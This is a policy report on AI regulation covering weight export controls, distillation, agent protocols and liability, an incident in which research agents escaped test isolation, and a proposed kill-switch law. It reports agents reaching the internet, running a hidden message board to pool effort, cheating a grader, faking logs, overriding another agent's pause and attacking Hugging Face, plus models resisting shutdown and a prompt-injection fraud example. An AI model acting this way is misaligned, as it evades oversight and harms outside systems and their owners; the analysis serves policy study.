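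In an October draft, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad and need a license for restricted ones. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, such as technology a company has published as open source.

The draft's numerical tests for restricted technologies include more than 10^26 FLOP of computation, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities in the world's top ten, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. China would also prohibit the export of a model of any size trained on "core" national data, and would restrict the export of one trained on "important" data.

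Future open releases would need a license, but the Chinese government would grant it automatically. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that this applies even to models above 2 trillion parameters. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said in published answers that foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps and over the internet, since the technology would not leave China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export. A developer that installed it in its own overseas cloud, where the risk is easier to control, could get an automatic license.

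Until the final catalog takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer or license any listed technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered, and state media say they are free to take their models abroad, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

For now, the draft would allow most open releases to continue. But the ministry would learn from registrations what companies plan to release, and the Chinese government could stop issuing licenses automatically. If it later decided that a particular model was too dangerous to publish, it would already have a procedure for blocking the release.

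### Private transfer and the AI Diffusion Rule

A developer might also send weights to a foreign cloud company that will host the model, or to a government that wants to run it on its own machines. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control such transfers with the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a new category, 4E091, to the US export control list for the weights of advanced closed models.

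The control applied to the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could use an exception to send weights to most countries, but not those under an American arms embargo. Other exporters needed a license for many destinations. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with chips made using American technology, and it set security conditions for storing the most advanced American models overseas, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

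The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. Because of the second exemption, the government did not restrict a closed model when anyone could download a better one. The rule would therefore cover fewer closed models as open-weight models improved. If the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by three months and nothing else changed, the rule would cover a new leading closed model for about three months.

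The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to begin, so the control on weights was never really tested in practice. The control list no longer includes a category that generally requires a license to send weights abroad, but the Commerce Department can still act against a single company, as it did with its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

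The American rule and the Chinese draft are both stricter about giving weights to one customer than about giving them to everyone. Under the draft, a Chinese developer would need an ordinary license to install a restricted model at a bank in Brazil, but could publish the same model under an automatic license and let the bank download it. The rules make some sense as industrial policy, because each government wants the influence and research that come with open models, but they are backwards as protection against misuse.

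### Theft and the duty to keep weights secure

Stealing weights is already a crime, so the newer laws mostly regulate the organizations that hold them. The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and the physical equipment that holds it. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must decide which attackers it is defending against, including criminals and its own staff, and choose its protections to match. The duty lasts until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Like the Diffusion Rule, the Code exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

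California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they protect unreleased weights. The FRONTIER Act would require the same. Both cover unauthorized changes as well as copying, because an intruder could alter the weights to make a model behave badly for customers who still trust it.

The large size of weight files can help developers detect theft. A typical answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kilobytes, so an 800-gigabyte set of weights is as much data as 200 million answers. A company that strictly limits how much data can leave its servers has a good chance of noticing a theft over the network before the transfer finishes. These limits don't stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive, so companies also encrypt weights and limit who can handle them.

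A regulator can check measures like these without knowing how dangerous the model is, so security duties are among the easier rules to enforce. But the measures have to stop every theft, because a single thief can publish the weights and leave the government no better off than if the developer had published them.

### Distillation

In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

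The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass a customer's requests to an American model and conceal where the requests come from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If one route stopped working, their software switched to another.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the Claude and GPT models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights under a permissive license.

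The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but that claim is hard to judge from the number of tokens. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of the 15 trillion in the example model's training data. However, a strong model's step-by-step solutions to hard problems can teach another model much more than the same amount of ordinary web text. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

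China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, reports that a spokesperson called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral method used by developers everywhere, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

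Distillation is common, as the ministry says, and the advisory itself accepts that it can be legitimate. The dispute is mostly about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. They can close the account of a customer who breaks those terms, or sue, but the named customer may be a reseller with no assets, and an American judgment is hard to collect in China. Copyright is unlikely to help them either, because American law protects only works with a human author.

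Limits on access are more practical. In April 2026 the White House promised to help developers share information and detect unauthorized extraction, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Sharing information matters because a distiller can spread its requests among several providers so that no single one sees the whole pattern. The September advisory lists warning signs for companies to look for, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Anthropic has since stopped users from editing conversation history, as Zhou describes, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

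The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This could spoil stolen training data, but companies will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. A university laboratory that sends thousands of similar questions for an experiment might get worse answers without finding out why.

Export law is poorly suited to regulating distillation because it is doubtful that access to a hosted model counts as an export. Putting a company on the Entity List wouldn't remove that doubt, though it would more clearly affect sales of chips and other goods to that company. Congress could pass a law specifically against unauthorized large-scale extraction, but it would need to allow for the many developers who distill their own models or have permission to distill someone else's.

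| Route | Main rules and limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | EU duties for systemic-risk models; possible new assessment under the proposed FRONTIER Act; automatic licenses in China's draft | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Private transfer | China's registration and draft licensing; the American control ended with the Diffusion Rule | The recipient may pass the weights on |
| Theft | Security duties in the EU and California; criminal law | One failure is enough |
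| Distillation | Terms of use; limits on access | Resellers hide the real customer |

### What restriction would gain and cost

The case for restricting publication depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, put the best open-weight model on December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

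Raschka's estimate comes from general benchmark scores, and a model can match another's score without being as useful for a particular crime. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so downloadable models are further behind the best existing model than the estimate suggests. Even so, a dangerous ability found in a closed model today will probably appear in a downloadable model within a year.

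A six-month delay is valuable if defenders use it. Software companies can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before criminals have an equally good one. The delay would help much less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than installing a software update. The argument for restriction is therefore stronger for a model that could help someone start a pandemic than for one that is good at hacking.

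Safeguards don't change this much. Researchers have repeatedly found that modest fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's refusals. Fine-tuning on 10 million harmful tokens, as in the earlier example, takes 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about 14 hours on one H100 at half its peak speed, or less than an hour on 16. Developers can make safeguards harder to remove, but determined attackers have usually removed them anyway. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, since the model then learns less that is dangerous. But this also makes the model less useful to honest scientists, and an attacker who has the missing material can train the model on it.

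Supporters of open weights can point to large benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same model, while the provider of a hosted model may change or withdraw it. The account 玉渊谭天 adds that testing a model for danger takes far less computing power than training it, so open weights let more countries do their own safety work. This argument is sound, though the account has an obvious interest in praising Chinese policy.

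Open models also put pressure on prices. Webster notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper competitors that customers can run and adapt themselves. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which large American technology companies warned that restrictions would weaken competition and drive users to Chinese systems. These claims shouldn't be dismissed, but they need checking because some of the signatories would profit from openness. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to the people who run these models.

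Independence from suppliers was a fairly abstract benefit of open-weight models until June 2026, when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and its customers lost access the same evening. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines would have been unaffected. For a hospital or a foreign government, this reliability may matter more than having a model that is a few months more advanced.

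Restricting the release of most models would therefore have considerable drawbacks and prevent little harm. The case for restriction is stronger for a model that gives substantial new help with weapons of mass destruction, because its developer can't undo the release. A rule aimed only at such models would need to apply before release and would require tests good enough to identify them.

### Why one country's restriction does little

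The extra harm from releasing a model's weights depends on what people could already get without them, and the best alternative to an open model is now usually Chinese. If Congress had banned the publication of Ergo, a criminal could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, which was about three months more advanced by Raschka's figures. The ban would have kept an American model from researchers and businesses without denying the criminal much.

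American export controls can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing the models it builds. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right points. They can slow the developer down by restricting its access to chips or, perhaps, to American models for distillation.

Banning Chinese weights inside the United States would also do little to prevent misuse, because criminals would ignore the ban. Brookings opposes a ban, comparing it to the steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese carmakers took over markets abroad. A ban on weights would probably be harder to enforce than those tariffs, since weights can be downloaded without passing through customs. Keeping foreign models out of sensitive government systems is easier to defend,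 because the government controls what it buys and a hidden flaw in a model could do serious damage there.

A developer can also argue that its model adds no danger because a rival has already released one that gives the same help. Allowing this argument would let each release lower the standard for the next. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this. It excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model, so a developer could cite a textbook but not a Chinese chatbot.

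Restrictions on model weights have the most effect when the country with the most capable open-weight developers imposes them. At the end of 2026 that country is China. If China stopped issuing automatic licenses, it would slow the spread of advanced weights more than the United States or the European Union could by acting alone. But American developers are only about three months behind Chinese developers in open models, so they could soon fill most of the gap unless the United States also imposed restrictions.

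## Rules on connecting AI systems to tools, networks and each other

A developer or customer can give a model a great deal of power by connecting it to other systems, even if the developer keeps the model's weights private. The retailer in the earlier example did this when it turned a hosted model into an agent that could make payments.

A connected model can call tools, for instance to search a database or run code. It can read outside data such as emails and web pages, where an attacker may have placed text to misdirect it (prompt injection). It can act through accounts, so a supplier that receives an order from a retailer's account sees only the retailer's name. It can also delegate work to other agents, including other companies' agents.

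### What the shared protocols standardize

Two shared protocols have made these connections much easier. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect models to tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents work with each other. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit for open-source projects, now hosts both.

Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 AI applications to 50 tools might take 500 separate connectors, one for each pair. A shared protocol reduces that to 60, because each application and each tool needs only one.

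Under MCP, a small program called a server connects each tool to the AI application. The server sends the application a plain-language list of what the tool can do. The model picks an action, the application sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task, follow the progress and collect the result without being told which model the first agent runs on.

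The protocols standardize message formats, much as email standards do. They don't establish whether a tool's description is true, whether the person behind an agent agreed to a purchase, or who pays if something goes wrong. Both support standard login methods, but an operator can run an MCP server without requiring a login.

MCP also lets a server ask the user for more information partway through a task. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a server could use these requests to collect passwords. MCP's documentation advises against asking for sensitive information this way, but a dishonest server owner can ignore the advice.

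Engineers are working on some of these gaps. *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (2026), a draft submitted to the main internet standards body, proposes a way to show which human authorized an agent and how far the agent's authority goes. It describes an architecture, so someone would still have to write the protocol.

### An agent that hires another company's agent

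Suppose the retailer asks its purchasing agent to arrange shipping for a batch of winter coats. The agent hires a second agent, run by a logistics company, and authorizes it to pay a carrier up to $40,000 from the retailer's account. One carrier's listing is fake and contains hidden instructions for AI systems to pay the full price in advance. The logistics agent pays a fraudster $40,000, and the coats never leave the port.

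Apart from the fraudster and the bank, up to six companies are involved: the retailer, the logistics company, the supplier of each agent's software and the host of each model.

Before the agents make a deal, the retailer needs to know that the second agent belongs to a real logistics company. An agent card without proof of ownership shows only that someone set up a web page. The logistics company needs to know that the purchasing agent is allowed to spend the retailer's money. A deal may bind both companies even if no employee reviews it, because most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows two automated programs to form a contract.

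Afterward, each company has only part of the record. The retailer's log contains its agent's requests, the logistics company's log contains the fake listing, and the model hosts may have kept the prompts. Unless a law or contract requires otherwise, the logistics company could delete its log the following week. A useful rule would make both companies record the handover under a shared task number and keep the record for as long as a claim is likely to take.

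The retailer can switch off its own agent and cancel the payment authority within seconds, but it cannot control the logistics company's agent. The logistics company can, but its staff may not notice the problem until Monday. By then, only the bank may be able to freeze the money. An agent's identity should therefore include a way to reach a responsible person quickly.

Who pays depends mostly on contracts. The retailer could claim against the logistics company, which agreed to find a carrier but chose a fake one. But the logistics company's terms may limit claims to its fee, and the software suppliers and model hosts probably limit their liability too. If the retailer's own agent had chosen the fake listing, the retailer might only be able to claim against the fraudster.

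Courts are unlikely to accept that the agent itself is to blame. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger for wrong information from its website chatbot, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case involved one company and one customer, so it gives little guidance on how to divide a loss among six companies.

New European law would not help the retailer much either. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It lets individuals claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but it would not cover the retailer's $40,000 loss. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability.

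A legislature could make whoever runs an agent liable for what it does, unless the businesses involved agree otherwise. The victim would then know whom to sue. But a small company might have to pay for a flaw in a model it cannot inspect.

### Controls that a rule could require

Several of the retailer's problems would be easier to solve if agents had reliable identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that each running copy of an AI system could have an identifier linked to information about that copy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) also proposes tools for tying an agent to a legally responsible person or company, and for detecting and undoing harmful actions.

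Many people now give an agent their own password. NIST objects that nobody can then tell the person's actions from the agent's, and wants agents to have their own credentials. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry proposal, would give each agent a short-lived identity tied to a digital signature of its current code and model. Systems would recheck this identity at every critical operation, so an agent altered during a job would fail the check.

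Identifiers create a privacy problem, because shops could use them to track a person's agent across the internet. Governments could make identifiers work like license plates, which anyone can read but only some authorities can trace to an owner. Criminals who run open-weight models would not register their agents, but banks and marketplaces could refuse to deal with agents that had no valid identifier.

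Limiting agents' permissions would reduce the damage even when nobody knows who is responsible. If the purchasing agent had passed on only the authority to pay a $4,000 deposit, the retailer would have lost a tenth as much. NIST describes emerging standards that would narrow an agent's authority each time it delegates. It also warns that agents may find forgotten passwords and use them to gain more access, so a company has to clean up its old accounts.

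An agent's logs are useful only if the agent can't edit them. The agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of theirs, so a rule should require a separate system to record what an agent does. The rule should also limit who can read the records, because a purchasing agent's log may contain a lot of other people's email.

Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as paying a new supplier. It works badly as a general safeguard because people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. The Hugging Face attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Reviewing each action for ten seconds would have taken one person about 47 hours.

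Isolation matters more for agents in training or tests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) recommends disposable computing environments, communication between agents only through intended channels, and a strict list of permitted network addresses. ("Super intelligence" is the document's term for AI.) The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in these defenses. This is a sensible assumption after the events of July, and it means developers can't rely on a single barrier.

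Critical infrastructure needs stricter limits. An agent can safely read sensor data from a power station if the connection is one-way. A rule could allow this but forbid agents to operate the controls, or require a human to carry out each change. The three agencies also recommend that tests use AI systems to attack a developer's safeguards only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems.

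### Which government rules are binding

The US government's work on agents is voluntary. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on identifying agents and controlling their access. The comment period ended in April, and a later post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), set out design principles in October. A NIST draft (2026) classifies attacks on agents and possible defenses, with comments due by December 18.

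Voluntary standards can have legal effects. A government department can require its suppliers to follow them, and a court can consider them when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. But much of this work is still in draft, so a company would have trouble showing that it complies.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is also voluntary, so ignoring it is not an offense in itself, but it gives the retailer a good checklist. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deployment, name the people accountable for the agent, and require human approval at important points. It also covers technical controls and user training.

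The EU AI Act, which is binding, has no separate category for agents, but it defines AI systems broadly enough to include most of them. The duties depend on what the agent is for. An agent that sorts job applications is generally high-risk, so from December 2027 its provider will have to design it for human oversight and automatic logging, and the company using it will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The retailer's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, however much money it spends.

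The Act also requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of most free open-source tools are exempt. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties.

These rules work well when companies choose their suppliers in advance. But an agent may find and hire another agent during a task, creating a new supply chain within seconds and without anyone signing an agreement.

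The Act's transparency rules have a similar gap. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but the duty covers only systems that interact directly with people, so it would not require the purchasing agent to identify itself to the logistics agent.

China's binding filing rules can cover an agent that a company offers to the public as a generative AI service. But the tests described earlier mostly check a model's answers to questions, so a model could pass them without anyone examining what it does with a payment system. In February 2026 China's industry ministry warned users about the security risks of badly configured copies of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, but the warning did not impose a licensing requirement.

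| Measure | What it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's work on agents | Identity, permissions, protocols and attacks | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Agents in training and tests | No |
| Singapore's framework | Companies that deploy agents | No |
| EU AI Act | Models and systems, with duties that depend on risk and use | Yes, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
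| China's filing rules | Generative AI services for the public | Yes |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Access to the largest digital platforms | Yes |

### Rules that require connection

Unlike the other measures, the EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to stop the largest platforms from shutting out competitors. It requires some companies to open their systems to others. Google and Apple, for example, must let rivals use the same phone operating system features as their own services. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI services that compete with Google's Gemini on Android.

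A company that controls a popular platform can present a refusal to connect as a security measure, sometimes rightly. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on customers' behalf, and complained that the agent did not identify itself. A shop has good reasons to want to know when software is using a customer's account, but it also has an interest in keeping customers away from an agent that might send them to a cheaper shop.

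Competition rules and security rules can work together if a platform applies the same conditions to its own agents as to a rival's. Google could require every assistant on Android to have an identifier and ask before making a payment, as long as it required the same of Gemini. The Digital Markets Act leaves room for this because it lets a platform take necessary and proportionate steps to protect its operating system. Regulators will have a harder time with conditions that look neutral but only the platform's own agent can easily meet.

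### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI agents had been making unauthorized connections for about two months when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behavior to training runs for research models that the company did not plan to release. On May 12 an agent used a shared internal service to leave a note for other agents. On May 26 an agent reached the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent.

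An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. But when the agents overloaded the shared service in early July, the leaders handling the failure didn't know that agents had turned it into a message board. Repairs erased the messages, OpenAI resumed its tests, and by July 8 the agents had built a new board.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Stuck agents divided up the work, shared what they found and began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Most had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

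The agents also influenced one another. One agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems outside the test. Another then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Most of the controls described above depend on authority coming from a person, so an agent that treats another agent's message as permission undermines them.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to notify others before it knows who attacked it. Agent identifiers might not have prevented this delay, since the agents used stolen credentials. Identifiers would help more with agents whose owners want them to follow the rules.

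Few binding duties clearly applied. California concluded that its incident reporting law did not apply, though the loss-of-control category in the proposed FRONTIER Act might have.

In Europe, the answer depends on how courts read the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes death, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts.

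It is unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models, such as the internal model behind most of the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, during the incident. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the rest of the episode under the Act, but a future breach might not involve a released model.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but, according to LawAI, did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

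Computer-crime law is also a poor fit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punishes people who intend to break in, and OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face, though an expert quoted by KQED said a similar intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the act. Hugging Face could still try to sue for negligence, and the outcome would depend on how carefully OpenAI had isolated its tests.

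The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA come closest to describing what went wrong. They define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise their operator's controls, even if nobody outside is affected. The unintended internet access on May 26 appears to fit this definition. If the practices had been in place and mandatory then, the government might have heard about the problem six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Shutdown rules such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would have helped only once somebody understood what the agents were doing.

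Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued in Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that Congress should consider mandatory incident reports, independent evaluations and cybersecurity standards. Security standards for test environments would probably have done the most to prevent this breach, since incident reports come after an incident and independent evaluations depend on the same kind of testing that went wrong here.

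### Why thresholds for single models miss some risks

SB 53 requires reports only on incidents that involve a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI says its internal model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the public doesn't know whether either model's training exceeded that threshold. LawAI therefore recommends that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, whatever the model's size.

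This would fix the reporting rule, but training compute also reveals nothing about how many copies of a model are running or whether they can communicate. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an agent has a 1 percent chance of working out each one. The chance that one agent completes the attack alone is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

If 1,200 agents try separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is still only about 0.12 percent. Now suppose that whenever one agent works out a step, it tells the others. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 solves a given step is:

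1 − 0.99^1200 ≈ 0.99999

The group will almost certainly complete all three steps, although the model is the same. The calculation exaggerates the effect, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. Even so, around 1,200 agents found the message board at OpenAI, and the company concluded that pooling their work made them far more capable than any one agent.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways that groups of agents can fail. Agents with compatible goals may get in each other's way, agents with opposing goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when people don't want them to. The July breach mainly involved unwanted cooperation, although some agents also disrupted each other's work. Testing one copy of a model at a time would probably not reveal any of these problems.

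*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, suggests that very general abilities could first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are unexceptional individually. It proposes keeping such agents in controlled markets, with records of their transactions and limits on their contact with the outside world. This would be easier to do with a company's own agents than with millions that people already run on the open internet.

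Rules on companies could cover the July breach, because one large developer ran all the agents. They would do less about the retailer and the logistics company, which are far too small to count as frontier developers and may use models below every threshold. To cover such chains, a legislature could put duties on the businesses that many agents use, such as marketplaces and payment companies.

Stock exchanges already do something similar. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped to send American share prices sharply down and back up within minutes. Regulators then introduced rules that pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too quickly, regardless of which program caused the movement. A payment company could pause transfers after a sudden surge in orders from agents. But it could only do this on its own network, and the agents at OpenAI communicated through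 a service that was not designed for messages.

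## Shutdown orders, pauses and bans

When a payment company pauses transfers, the AI agents keep running. Several bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would go further. One would let the government order a company to switch off a model, and another would halt the construction of AI data centers. A third would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, which roughly means AI that outperforms people at most kinds of thinking.

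### Who would need an off switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. They cited the breach as a reason for the bill, but the posted draft is dated July 13, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out.

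The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company if it meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices, offer that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The developer with the 2 × 10^26 FLOP model and $4 billion in revenue would probably be covered.

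Like the cost test in SB 1047, this one would exempt more capable models as computing got cheaper. At half its peak speed, an H100 takes about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a training run that large costs $112 million and the bill covers the model, but at $1 an hour the run costs $56 million and the model is exempt. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could correct for this when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, which it would have to do every year.

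The bill doesn't cover a company that only uses its model internally, and probably doesn't cover one that only publishes weights for download. But coverage depends on who operates a system, so the bill could apply to a cloud company that earned enough from hosting someone else's open-weight model.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. For example, a hospital that uses the model to schedule operations would much prefer switching to an earlier version to losing access completely.

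### When the government could order a shutdown

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

One kind of incident the bill covers is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no harm. They include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down, and a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system. They also include "loss of control", which the bill defines as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

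That last definition is very broad. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test and the agent deletes the test instead, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days, so CISA could receive many reports about trivial failures. The bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident, which limits how the government can respond to such failures but doesn't reduce the number of reports.

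The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without an exclusion, companies would have a reason to avoid tests that provoke bad behavior. But OpenAI said the July breach occurred during "an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, so the company could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could settle the matter by specifying that the exclusion ends as soon as a model affects any system outside the test.

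A company that received an order would have to carry it out, tell its users and preserve the model's weights and activity records for investigators. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

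Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Our developer earns about $11 million a day, so it could not afford to ignore an order for long. A company with ten times the revenue could, though the Attorney General could also take it to court. The penalties are weakened by a clause under which a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this clause could let a company whose off switch failed during an emergency escape a fine by repairing the switch three weeks later.

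This is still a better procedure than the one behind the June letter to Anthropic, because the bill specifies the grounds for an order, requires a report to Congress and identifies a court. But it sets no expiry date for orders. An order could also require a company to suspend any account the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the service's own terms. Because minor incidents are so common, an administration that wanted to cut off a particular customer could probably find one to justify an order.

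### What an order can reach

A provider carries out an order against a hosted model by no longer passing requests to the model's servers and shutting down the programs that hold its weights in memory. Customers' agents then fail at their next step, because each step needs a new answer from the model. Ordinary software that an agent has already installed elsewhere would keep running, because it doesn't need the model.

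An order binds only the company that receives it, so it doesn't cover copies of the weights that other people have downloaded or stolen. The government could pursue American holders of those copies under other laws, but not someone running a server in a country that declines to help. In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year because of attacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the kind of model on which a shutdown works best.

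A model might also resist being shut down. Semafor notes that models can try to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that people have already caught them trying all three. Copying a large model is harder than spreading a computer virus. The example model's 800 gigabytes of weights would fill the memory of ten H100s, so a runaway copy would need a powerful server, whose owner might notice. An off switch should run on separate equipment that the model can't reach, and the company should practice using it. The bill requires companies to be able to shut a model down but doesn't require drills, so CISA would have to add that requirement.

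Supporters say a reliable switch would help the industry too. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to the brakes that let a car go fast. ControlAI also supports the bill but wants further measures against superintelligence, since a shutdown order comes after something has gone wrong.

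### Pausing construction

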